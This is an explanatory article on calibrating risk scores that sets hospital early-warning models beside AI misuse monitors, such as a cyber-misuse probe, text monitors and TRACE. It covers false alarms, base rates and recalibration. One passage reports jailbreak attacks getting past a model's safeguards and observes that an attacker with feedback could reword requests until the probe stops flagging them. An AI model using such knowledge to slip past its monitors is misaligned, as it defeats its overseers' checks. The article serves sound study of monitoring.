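The probe that Alfano and colleagues built has much better published figures than the sepsis model. It is a small neural network of about 350,000 parameters attached to Reflection AI's language model Beam, and it scores each token using a running summary of the session. It flags a chunk when any token's score exceeds the threshold, and it flags a transcript when it flags any chunk.

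The formula works only if *b*, *t* and *f* all use the same unit. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign validation transcripts, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful test chunks. These figures cannot be used together as *f* and *t*, because 5% is a share of transcripts and 93.1% is a share of chunks. A test transcript contained about 19 scored chunks on average, and as with messages and conversations, the two units have different false-positive rates.

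Alfano and colleagues also report both rates for each unit:

| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught | Benign chunks flagged | Harmful transcripts caught | Benign transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

The probe's 20-point lead on chunks shrinks to 1.5 points on transcripts. A company that wants to find bad sessions for later review would gain little accuracy by switching to the probe, though it would use much less computing power. The lead on chunks matters more to a company that wants to interrupt the model at the right moment.

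Even with matching units, the positive predictive value depends on which transcripts are used to measure the false positive rate. If 1 chunk in 1,000 is harmful, the mismatched rates give a positive predictive value of 1.8%, and the chunk rates give 0.9%. But 45% of the test transcripts contained harm, and the probe flagged 21.0% of the benign chunks in those transcripts, compared with 0.80% of the chunks in wholly benign ones. Harmful transcripts are presumably rare in live traffic, so the false positive rate there should be closer to 0.80%, which would raise the positive predictive value to about 10%. Some of the flags counted as false positives in harmful transcripts may also be correct, because the researchers looked at these chunks and thought that many contained harm the labelling model had missed.

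### Which harmless sessions?

The false-positive rate at a fixed threshold also varies with the type of benign transcript. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 5.4% of benign test transcripts but only 0.56% of 3,217 benign sessions in which real users worked with coding agents. It flagged 19% of benign transcripts from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, though that figure is very uncertain. A benign session about network security looks more like an attack than one about a web page does.

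The next table shows how much this matters. The unit is a transcript or session throughout, and the table also includes a stricter threshold that Alfano and colleagues set to flag at most 1% of benign validation transcripts.

| Threshold setting | Harmless material | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Positive predictive value at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Test transcripts | 94.1% | 5.44% | 1.7% | 0.02% |
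| 5% | Coding sessions | 94.1% | 0.56% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 1% | Test transcripts | 80.2% | 0.98% | 7.6% | 0.08% |
| 1% | Coding sessions | 80.2% | 0.09% | 47% | 0.9% |

The 47% is based on only three false alarms, so a few more or fewer would change it a lot. The rows for coding sessions also assume that the probe would catch harmful sessions there as often as it did in the test set, which nobody has measured. Even the part of the test set taken from deployment doesn't represent live traffic, because 45% of those transcripts contained harm, and the researchers must have selected them.

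Very low false-positive rates are hard to demonstrate. A text monitor built on GLM-5.3 Flash flagged none of the 3,217 coding sessions, but Alfano and colleagues calculate that its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.12%. At that rate and a base rate of 1 harmful session in 100,000, fewer than 1% of flags would be correct, even if the monitor caught every harmful session. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

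AUROC can also favour the wrong monitor when harm is rare. In a test on 1,000 harmful and 750 benign cybersecurity requests, the probe had a higher AUROC than Kimi K3 (0.962 against 0.948). At the stricter setting, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the benign ones, while Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged 0.13%. With 1 harmful request in 1,000, about 3% of the probe's flags would be correct, compared with about 31% of Kimi K3's. The 0.13% is a single benign request, so the 31% is only a rough estimate. But all three text monitors in the test ranked requests better than the probe did at false-positive rates below 10%.

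### Which criticisms apply to AI monitors

The AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan comes from one sepsis model and is no reason to expect AI monitors to rank cases badly. Probes trained on labelled harm have scored much higher in tests. Poor ranking is more of a concern for anomaly scores, some of which have performed close to chance on the tasks they were tested on.

Singh's objection to Epic's labels also applies to the cyber-misuse probe. Epic's model learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and the probe learned to predict which chunks a language model would label harmful. If the test labels come from the same source as the training labels, a monitor can score better by reproducing that source's mistakes. Alfano and colleagues built the probe, the labelling procedure and much of the test set, so their figures are more like Epic's evaluation of its own model than Michigan's external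 validation.

The criticism that alerts repeat what staff already know also applies here, since a model may refuse a harmful request without a monitor. To test what the probe added, the researchers took recorded attacks by Gray Swan's automated attacker that had got past Beam's existing safeguards, and checked which ones the probe would have flagged by the end of the model's turn. With the probe, the share of attack attempts that succeeded unflagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. Of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour Gray Swan tried to elicit, 77 had at least one successful attack before monitoring, and 16 still had an unflagged one afterwards. However, the attacker got no feedback from the probe, and one that did could keep rewording its requests until they passed.

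Warning time matters even more for agents than for patients. A doctor may still be able to treat a patient after a late alert, but an agent can delete a database in the seconds before a late flag. The probe raised its first flag before or during the first harmful chunk in 66% of the 2,828 harmful test transcripts and in a later chunk in 28%. It raised no flag in the other 6%.

On a hospital ward, each false alarm takes up a clinician's time. An AI developer can reduce this burden by sending flagged sessions to a slower, more accurate automated monitor and having people read only those it also flags. Suppose both monitors catch 90% of harmful sessions and flag 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a million sessions would produce about 100 false flags and 8 correct ones after the second check, raising the positive predictive value from 0.09%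 to 7.5%. Real monitors are likely to share some errors, because both can flag legitimate security work as an attack. If the first monitor interrupts sessions while the second checks them, customers in about 10,000 harmless sessions would still have to wait.

Hospitals can calculate positive predictive values directly from recorded outcomes, which AI developers mostly cannot do. Edelson and colleagues, for example, had records of 16,693 patients who deteriorated. Every positive predictive value given here for the cyber-misuse probe depends on an assumed base rate. If 1 coding session in 10,000 is harmful instead of 1 in 1,000, the 14% in the table falls to 1.7%.

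## Calibration: turning a score into a probability

A calibrated model gives each score its own probability, whereas a positive predictive value gives every flagged case the same one, whether its score is just over the threshold or far above it. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* writes the requirement for calibration as P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *r*) = *r* for every value of *r*, where *S* is the stated probability and *Y* is 1 if the outcome occurs.

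Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, tested on two million UK patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

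### Fitting the map

The first step is to collect scores and wait until the time window for the outcome has closed. The cases should be a random sample of what the monitor will watch, because a file of flagged sessions holds no information about harm among the rest. The second step is to fit a map from score to probability. Suppose a developer has followed up 10,000 sessions, 200 of them harmful:

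| Score | Sessions | Harmful | Bins | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 6,000 | 12 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 700 | 38 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 9.1% |
| 0.8–1 | 300 | 100 | 33% | 33% | 26% |

Binning uses the observed rate in each band. Here it gives a lower probability to scores of 0.4–0.6 than to scores of 0.2–0.4, which may well be chance. Isotonic regression doesn't let the probability fall as the score rises. Where the observed rates do fall, it pools the neighbours, so the two middle bands become 50 harmful sessions in 3,000, or 1.7%. (In practice it works on individual scores instead of bands.)

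Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, *A* and *B*:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(*As* + *B*))

This is logistic regression with the score *s* as its only input. Fitted to the sessions above, with the middle of each band as the score, *A* is about −6.2 and *B* about 6.7. With only two numbers to fit, the curve is less sensitive to chance than the other maps, but it can have the wrong shape, and here it puts the top band at 26% instead of 33%. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) also gives a version for small samples, in which each harmful case counts as (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) instead of 1, where *N* is the number of harmful cases. With eight harmful cases, each counts as 0.9. Harmless cases count as slightly more than 0. This keeps the curve from going to probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 when the score happens to separate harmful from harmless cases perfectly in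 a small sample.

If the score already looks like a probability, it is better to fit the curve to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*

Changing *b* moves all the probabilities up or down, and changing *a* spreads them out or squeezes them together. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) points out that an already calibrated score passes through unchanged, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

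The third step is to test the map on cases that weren't used to fit it. *Confidence scores for gated automation* splits its data into ten parts and applies to each part a map fitted on the other nine. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) did the same with two halves to correct the probabilities reported by seven language models. Calibration error fell for all seven, by a factor of 5 to 11 for the four without special training. AUROC changed by at most 0.003. A map that always rises with the score can't change the ranking, as *CaliPPer* (2026) notes, so these small changes presumably come from using a different map for each half.

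Platt scaling can still leave large errors. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that separate correct from incorrect medical statements. The probes ranked statements well, but their outputs differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 34 percentage points. Platt scaling reduced this gap to 13.5 points. Isotonic regression reduced it only to 23 points, probably because it fit noise in a small sample.

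### Measuring calibration

Suppose a map assigns probabilities of 1%, 10% or 40% to 1,000 fresh sessions:

| Predicted | Sessions | Harmful sessions expected | Harmful sessions found | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 16 | 2% |
| 10% | 150 | 15 | 15 | 10% |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 12 | 24% |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 43 | 43 | 4.3% |

In the formulas below, *p* is a session's predicted probability, *y* is 1 if the session was harmful and 0 if not, and *N* is the number of sessions.

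| Measure | Formula | Here | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration in the large | Σ*y* / Σ*p* | 43/43 = 1 | 1 |
| Calibration slope | *b* in: log-odds of harm = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *p* | 0.66 | 1 |
| Expected calibration error | Σ (group size / *N*) × gap between predicted and observed rate | 0.016 | 0 |
| Brier score | Σ(*p* − *y*)² / *N* | 0.0397 | 0 |

Calibration in the large is perfect here because the map's errors cancel out. It puts low risks too low and high risks too high. The slope of 0.66 shows this, as does a calibration curve, which plots the observed rate against the predicted one. The curve starts above the diagonal, at 2% for a prediction of 1%, and ends below it, at 24% for a prediction of 40%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) recommend the curve over any single number in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, because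 a summary such as the expected calibration error doesn't show where the predictions go wrong or in which direction.

Expected calibration error is especially misleading for rare harms. By convention, an error below 0.05 is good. But if a monitor gives every session a 1% chance of harm when the true rate is 1 in 10,000, its error is 0.0099, even though every probability is a hundred times too high. The ratio of observed to expected harms, 0.01, makes the problem obvious.

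The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Predicting the average risk of 4.3% for every session would score 0.0412. The map scores 0.0397, which is 3.6% lower and therefore better. Correcting its three predictions to 2%, 10% and 24% would increase the improvement to 6.9% without changing the ranking.

Better probabilities can make a model look worse on other measures. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues recalibrated a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, using data from 894 women. The model had underestimated the risk, with 23% more cancers than it predicted. Recalibration improved the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118 and left the AUROC at 0.911. But at the usual threshold of 10%, the share of women whom the model classified correctly fell from 79% to 69%, because many more women with benign tumours now exceeded it. The threshold implies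 that surgeons will accept up to nine unnecessary major operations to treat one cancer, and plain accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. (The researchers fitted and checked the new map on the same women, so its calibration on new patients would probably be less good.)

### A respectable ranking that adds little

*Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* (Covino, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) tested five scores on 50,645 patients at a hospital in Rome. Within 24 hours of arrival, 1,233 of them (2.4%) died or went to intensive care. NEWS had the highest AUROC, 0.782. The Rapid Emergency Medicine Score (REMS), which unlike NEWS gives points for age, had an AUROC of 0.752 but the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.0220. Giving every patient the average risk of 2.4% would have given a Brier score of 0.0238.

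The best of the five scores therefore reduced the squared error by less than 8%, and NEWS2, the worst, by less than 4%. When a model is calibrated, its improvement in squared error over predicting the average risk for everyone equals the variance of its predictions. An improvement of 0.0018 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so most patients' predicted risks must have been close to the average, with a small number much higher. These reductions may be overestimates, because Covino and colleagues apparently fitted the probabilities to the same patients they tested them on.

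A warning score can be useful even if it improves the Brier score only slightly. When an outcome is rare, even a patient at several times the average risk will probably be fine, so a large squared error remains whatever probability the model assigns. NEWS is still a reasonable basis for deciding whom to see first, because at one threshold 10.1% of the patients it flagged deteriorated, four times the average, and they accounted for 41.5% of all deteriorations.

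Covino and colleagues interpret the Brier scores as showing that REMS was the best calibrated. This is doubtful, because *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020) warns that the Brier score measures calibration poorly for rare outcomes, and the calibration slopes of REMS (0.997) and NEWS (0.950) were both close to 1. REMS may instead have been better at identifying a small group at very high risk. At its corresponding threshold, 15.2% of the patients it flagged deteriorated, though it caught only 33.9% of deteriorations.

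### Why a probe's 0.9 is not a 90% risk

Suppose a developer trains a probe on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, and its outputs are well calibrated for that mixture. Among training cases with an output of 0.9, there are nine harmful ones for every harmless one. Bayes' rule, in terms of odds, is

odds of harm at score *s* = (*π* / (1 − *π*)) × (*f*₁(*s*) / *f*₀(*s*))

where *π* is the base rate and *f*₁ and *f*₀ are, as before, how often harmful and harmless cases get that score. In training, *π* is 0.5 and the first factor is 1, so the second must be 9. If 1 case in 10,000 is harmful after deployment, the first factor becomes 1/9,999. The odds are then 9/9,999, and the probability of harm is 0.09%.

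Taking logarithms gives a correction for any pair of base rates:

corrected log-odds = probe's log-odds + log-odds of new base rate − log-odds of training base rate

For this example it is 2.20 − 9.21 − 0 = −7.01, which again is 0.09%. Other outputs change as follows:

| Probe's output | Probability of harm at 1 in 100 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 1.0% |
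| 0.999 | 91% | 9.1% |

When harm is rare, the difference between outputs of 0.99 and 0.999 matters far more than that between 0.5 and 0.9. But few harmless cases get such high outputs, so developers have little data to check whether these outputs are accurate.

Alfano and colleagues gave both classes equal weight when they trained their cyber-misuse probe. A probe trained this way needs the same correction, whatever the actual mix of classes in the training data.

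The correction assumes that the outputs were calibrated for the training mixture, which was far from true of the medical probes. It also assumes that *f*₁ and *f*₀ stay the same and only the base rate changes. Statisticians call this label shift, and *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) recommends testing for it rather than assuming it. Testing matters for the cyber-misuse probe, which flagged benign test transcripts about ten times as often as ordinary coding sessions. If it catches harmful sessions equally often in both settings, a correction based on the test transcripts would underestimate the risk after a flag in a coding session by a factor of about ten.

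### Percentiles, p-values and guaranteed error rates

Some numbers between 0 and 1 look like probabilities of harm but describe only normal cases:

| Number | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 97th percentile | 97% of normal reference cases score lower |
| Conformal p-value of 0.03 | A new normal case has at most a 3% chance of a p-value this low |
| False-positive rate of at most 3% | The alarm goes off for at most 3% of normal cases |
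| Calibrated probability of 3% | Of all cases given this number, 3% are harmful |

A conformal p-value is a percentile rank with a small adjustment that makes its guarantee exact:

p-value = (1 + number of normal cases scoring at least as high) / (number of normal cases + 1)

If 2 of 99 normal cases score at least as high as a new case, its p-value is 3/100, or 0.03. The calculation assumes that the new case is normal and uses no information about harmful cases, so a p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean the new case has a 97% chance of being harmful.

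Developers can use the same ranks to set an alarm threshold. With 99 normal cases and a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. A new normal case is equally likely to land at any rank, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. The guarantee requires only that new normal cases come from the same source as the old ones, so it would hold even for a detector that produced random numbers.

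### TRACE: harm rates for internal patterns

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, estimated a harm rate for each of 800 recurring patterns in a language model's activations, which they call concepts. TRACE assigns every token in a response to the nearest concept. For each concept, the researchers counted the training responses in which it appeared (*N*) and how many of those had a harmful label (*H*). The raw rate *H*/*N* is unreliable for rare concepts, so they shrank it towards the overall harmful rate *r*:

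*p* = (*H* + 10*r*) / (*N* + 10)

This is the same as adding ten imaginary responses that are harmful at the average rate, *r*. In one training pool, *r* was about a third. A concept that appeared in four responses, all harmful, would get 52% instead of 100%. If it appeared in 400 responses, all harmful, it would get 98%.

These frequencies were observed in an artificial pool, for which Garg and colleagues selected roughly equal numbers of harmful responses, refusals and other safe responses. In the corresponding test set, which they did not rebalance, 16% of responses were harmful, and the share in live use is presumably much lower. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the log-odds correction reduces the 52% to about 0.02%. A response also contains many concepts, each with its own rate, so no single concept's rate is the probability that the whole response is harmful.

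Shrinking by ten responses would also be too weak if harm were that rare. If a concept appeared in four responses and one was labeled harmful, that one label would raise its estimated rate to 7%, about 700 times the average.

Garg and colleagues don't present these rates as deployment risks. They rescale them to run from −1 to 1 and feed them, with other information, into a second network, which estimates a hazard *q* for each token. The running risk after *t* tokens is

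*R* = 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…(1 − *q*ₜ)

The cumulative risk can only rise as a response gets longer. A hazard of 0.001 per token gives a risk of 63% after 1,000 tokens, so small errors in the hazard can greatly change the estimated risk of a long response. On one of the two benchmarks, most of TRACE's false alarms came from the longest fifth of safe responses, though a rival detector had the same problem.

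The network's training gave harmful and safe responses equal total weight, so a running risk of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of harm. At that threshold, TRACE flagged 251 of 284 harmful responses and 65 of 1,441 safe ones in the same test set, so 79% of its flags were correct. With the same error rates and a base rate of 1 harmful response in 10,000, only about 0.2% of its flags would be correct. Garg and colleagues evaluated ranking and error rates but not calibration, so TRACE is best understood as a good detector built partly on shrunken harm rates.

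### Certified alarms for robots

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) produced a probability of failure that people can act on, for robots controlled by a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Their task was easier because failures are common and visible. In their largest simulated dataset, 1,258 of 2,180 attempts (58%) failed, and a video shows whether the robot put the bowl in the right compartment.

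Their probe reads the model's activations and produces a failure score at each step, which they note need not be a probability. They looked for an alarm threshold that meets two targets, rather than converting every score to a probability. The false-positive rate had to be at most *α*, and at least a share *β* of failures had to be caught before the robot makes its mistake. They tested candidate thresholds on 158 to 209 attempts with known outcomes, 92 to 120 of them failures, and accepted a threshold only if the evidence supported both targets with 90% confidence overall. This test is strict, since by my reckoning of the binomial test they describe, a threshold held to a 20% false-positive limit could raise at most 6 false alarms in 80 successful attempts.

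With the worst values that the targets allow, Bayes' rule gives a lower bound on the positive predictive value:

chance of failure after an alarm ≥ *πβ* / (*πβ* + (1 − *π*)*α*)

They repeated the procedure in 14 runs with different divisions of the data:

| Limit on false-positive rate | Minimum share of failures caught in time | Runs certified | Lower bound on correct alarms | Correct alarms on familiar tasks |
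|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 58% | 93% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 90% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 67% | 87% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 64% | 80% |

When no threshold passed, the method certified none. This is valuable because the developer learns before deployment that the data cannot support the guarantee. The two conformal methods in the comparison always returned a threshold, but with no guarantee about missed failures.

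On familiar tasks, the lower bound held in every certified run. On new tasks, it held in 70% to 100% of certified runs, depending on the targets. It sometimes failed partly because new tasks could have a different failure rate from the calibration data. Using the new tasks' own failure rate raised the share of runs in which the bound held from 80% to 100% at one setting, but lowered it from 70% to 60% at another.

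The bound is the same for every alarm, however high the score, and it depends heavily on the high failure rate. If only 1 attempt in 10,000 failed, the guaranteed share of correct alarms for the targets in the third row would fall from 71% to about 0.02%.

### How many harmful outcomes a map needs

*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) supported the usual minimum of 100 patients with the outcome. The study compared samples of different sizes, drawing 10,000 of each size at random from the records of over two million UK patients. With ten or fewer outcomes, the calibration curves were almost uninformative. For three of the six models tested, 100 outcomes gave an accurate curve. But QRISK2 overestimated the risk of the women it rated highest, and even samples with 1,000 outcomes didn't show the full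 extent of this. An AI monitor's calibration would probably be hard to check for the same reason, since its alarms depend on the highest scores, where cases are fewest.

In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated repeated tests of a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19. They assumed the model was perfectly calibrated, so any apparent error was due to chance.

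| Patients who deteriorated | Patients in total | Spread of the calibration curves over most of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 233 | 20–25 percentage points |
| 200 | 466 | 15–20 points |
| 408 | 949 | 5–15 points |
| 918 | 2,137 | 5–10 points |

Riley and colleagues recommend the third row for this model. The number would be different for a rare AI harm. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* finds that measuring the calibration slope requires fewer outcomes when the outcome is rarer or the model is better at ranking cases by risk. But rarity increases the total number of cases required much more than it reduces the number of outcomes required.

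These numbers are for checking a map. Building a full prediction model can require more outcomes, depending on how many inputs it has. In one example, *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* recommends at least about 310 outcomes for a regression model, or 31 for each adjustable number. Platt scaling has only two adjustable numbers. With very few outcomes, a developer can hold the slope fixed and estimate only the overall level of risk. The margin of error for that level is roughly 196% divided by the square root of the number of outcomes, or about 20% either way with 100 harmful sessions and 39% with 25.

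## Recalibrating a score for another hospital

Researchers fit a map from score to probability on patient records from particular hospitals. When another hospital adopts the score, the probabilities often lose more accuracy than the ranking of patients does.

### Why the same score can mean a different risk

If two hospitals differ only in how common the outcome is, the log-odds correction for base rates is enough. But the patients usually differ in other ways too, which changes the true-positive and false-positive rates. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compares two tests of an Epic score that predicts death within a year. At a threshold of 45, the score flagged 63% of the patients with metastatic cancer who died and 30% of those who survived. Among people aged 65 or older in the general population,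 it flagged 23% of those who died and 2% of those who survived.

Testing habits also matter when a score moves to another hospital. *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability* (van Klaveren, Zanos and colleagues, 2022) compared COVID-19 patients in New York and the Netherlands. Levels of some blood markers were higher where more patients had gone untested, perhaps because staff had tested the sicker patients. A typical test result can therefore mean something different in a hospital that tests everyone.

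Intensive care policies can change the outcome that a score predicts. In the Dutch hospitals, patients over 70 became less likely to enter intensive care as they got older, because doctors were reluctant to admit them. A model trained on those transfers would rate very old patients as low risk. In *Adding age and sex to improve adverse outcome prediction in suspected infection*, Turgman, Boelens and colleagues (2026) call intensive care admission a "practice-sensitive outcome". They found that 7.7% of emergency patients with suspected infection died within 30 days in Amsterdam, compared with 1.9% in Boston, yet the two hospitals sent similar shares to intensive care.

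### Four repairs

A hospital can change anything from one number in an existing formula to the whole formula. In the table, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the original inputs, and *z* is a new one.

| Repair | New log-odds | Data needed from the new hospital | Can the ranking change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the intercept | old log-odds + *d* | Old predictions and outcomes | No |
| Change intercept and slope | *a* + *b* × old log-odds | The same, with more outcomes | No, if *b* is above 0 |
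| Re-estimate the weights | *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … | Every input, and more outcomes still | Yes |
| Add predictors | *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *cz* | The new input as well | Yes |

Suppose one hospital predicts deaths with the formula

log-odds = −4 + *L* + 2*F*

where *L* is 1 for patients with low blood pressure, *F* is 1 for patients with fast breathing, and each is otherwise 0. Another hospital tries the formula on 10,000 patients. To keep the example simple, nobody has both signs. Half of the patients with low blood pressure are over 80, compared with a fifth of the patients in each of the other groups.

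| | Neither sign | Low blood pressure | Fast breathing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths | 80 (1.0%) | 40 (4.0%) | 30 (3.0%) |
| Risk from original formula | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| New intercept | 0.8% | 2.3% | 5.9% |
| New intercept and slope | 1.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Re-estimated weights | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Age added: 80 or under | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Age added: over 80 | 2.5% | 6.4% | 7.4% |

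The original formula predicts about 310 deaths, but only 150 patients died. Lowering the intercept from −4 to −4.76 makes the predictions add up to 150. They are still too high for fast breathing and too low for low blood pressure. Changing the slope as well gives

new log-odds = −1.9 + 0.65 × old log-odds

This brings the risk for fast breathing down to 3.9%. But neither repair can give low blood pressure a higher risk than fast breathing, because both keep the original order.

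Re-estimating the weights gives −4.60 + 1.42*L* + 1.12*F*, which matches all three death rates but makes low blood pressure a worse sign than fast breathing. Of the 150 patients who died, 87 were over 80. Adding age (*A* is 1 for patients over 80) gives −5.08 + 0.97*L* + 1.13*F* + 1.42*A*, and fast breathing is again the worse sign among patients in the same age group. Low blood pressure had looked worse because the patients who had it were older. But with only 40 deaths among patients with one sign and 30 among those with the other, either order could be due to chance.

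*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* shows the same progression in a fertility model, using real data. Changing the slope multiplied every weight by about 0.75. Re-estimating each weight separately changed the weight for male infertility from −0.101 to 0.051, so male infertility now slightly raised the predicted chance of a birth instead of lowering it.

More extensive repairs require estimating more numbers. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, updating the intercept required estimating one number, updating the intercept and slope required two, and refitting the model required 15. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, found that the first two repairs are often sufficient when the old and new settings are similar. They describe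 a procedure that compares the repairs statistically and selects the most conservative one that significantly improves the fit. When a hospital has to re-estimate weights from few patients, *Improving prediction models with new markers* suggests pulling the new weights towards those that updating only the intercept and slope would give.

A hospital that buys a proprietary score often can't see the formula or all its inputs. It can then change only the intercept and slope, however badly the score ranks its patients. A company that buys an AI monitor and receives only a score is in the same position.

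### NEWS with age and sex

NEWS does not include age, though older patients are more likely to die than younger ones with the same vital signs. In *Development and External Validation of the International Early Warning Score*, Candel, Nissen and colleagues (2023) developed a score to correct this, using data from 95,553 patients in three Dutch emergency departments, 2,314 of whom (2.4%) died in hospital. They then tested the score on 14,809 patients from two Danish emergency departments, 365 of whom died.

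Candel and colleagues re-estimated the NEWS weights and added age and sex as predictors, though they call the result a recalibrated NEWS. They fitted a logistic regression using the NEWS bands for each vital sign, then rounded the weights to whole points. Fever and slow breathing no longer add points. The finding on fever agrees with the old Welsh study of MEWS. Points for age start after 40 and reach 6 at 81–90 and 7 above 90. Men get more points than women.

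The next table shows calibration before and after recalibration, with the new score abbreviated to IEWS. The calibration intercept measures whether predictions are too high or too low overall. The ideal is 0, and a positive value means more patients died than predicted.

| Patients | Intercept: NEWS | Intercept: IEWS | Slope: NEWS | Slope: IEWS | AUROC: NEWS | AUROC: IEWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
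| Dutch, 18–65 | −0.68 | 0.15 | 1.32 | 1.47 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Dutch, 66–80 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 1.23 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Dutch, over 80 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 1.18 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| **Dutch, all** | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.24 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Danish, 18–65 | −1.05 | −0.52 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Danish, 66–80 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Danish, over 80 | 0.94 | −0.25 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
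| **Danish, all** | 0.20 | −0.21 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The new score is no better calibrated than NEWS across all Danish patients together, but it is better calibrated within age groups. NEWS overestimated the risk of younger patients and underestimated that of older ones, and these errors largely cancelled out in the total. If the intercept of 0.94 is read as a shift in log-odds, the odds of death among Danish patients over 80 were about 2.6 times what NEWS predicted and about 0.8 times what the new score predicted.

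The new score's ranking is less impressive than its overall AUROC suggests. Among Danish patients over 80, it ranked no better than NEWS (AUROC 0.77 against 0.78). Much of the overall gain must therefore come from placing older patients above younger ones, which doesn't help a nurse decide which of two 85-year-olds to see first but does help with decisions that depend on absolute risk. In the Dutch data, at a 5% risk threshold, Candel and colleagues calculate a benefit over NEWS equivalent to finding 15% more of the deaths with no extra false alarms.

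About 90% of the Dutch patients had no recorded level of consciousness, so the researchers filled in those values statistically. The Danish records had few such gaps, which makes the good result there more reassuring.

Even this score did poorly when Candel and Veldhuis (2025), in *Updating the International Early Warning Score with frailty*, tested it on 774 people who arrived by ambulance at a university hospital in Amsterdam. Its AUROC for death within 28 days was 0.65, and it substantially underestimated the risk. Adding a measure of frailty raised the AUROC only to 0.66. The sample included just 55 deaths, and the outcome covered a longer period than the original one. But 7.1% of these patients died, about three times the share in the Dutch development data, and Candel and Veldhuis suggest that age matters less when even young patients are seriously ill.

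### Ranking and probabilities in the second COVID-19 wave

A hospital's own patients and practices can change enough to make a score's probabilities inaccurate. In *Predicting Need for Escalation of Care or Death*, Crooks, West and colleagues (2022) built a daily score for COVID-19 patients at two hospitals in Nottingham, England. They fitted it on the first wave of 2020 and tested it on the second. For patients whom doctors considered suitable for intensive care, the outcome was intensive care admission or death the next day.

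The score ranked second-wave patients as well as first-wave ones, with a C statistic (the equivalent of AUROC for this kind of model) of 0.91 in both. But it overestimated risk in the second wave, and its calibration slope was 0.68. At that slope, when the model put one patient's daily risk at ten times another's, the true ratio was closer to five. A separate model for patients whom doctors would not send to intensive care had a similar slope, 0.69, and a C statistic of 0.88.

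Crooks and colleagues attribute the overestimation to changes in patients and practice, including the introduction of steroids and new rules about escalating care. But overfitting may explain much of the slope. They had built the main model from only 90 outcomes, and a resampling check on the first-wave data had already suggested shrinking its weights to about 0.70 of their original values. In that case, the probabilities would have been too extreme even without any changes at the hospitals.

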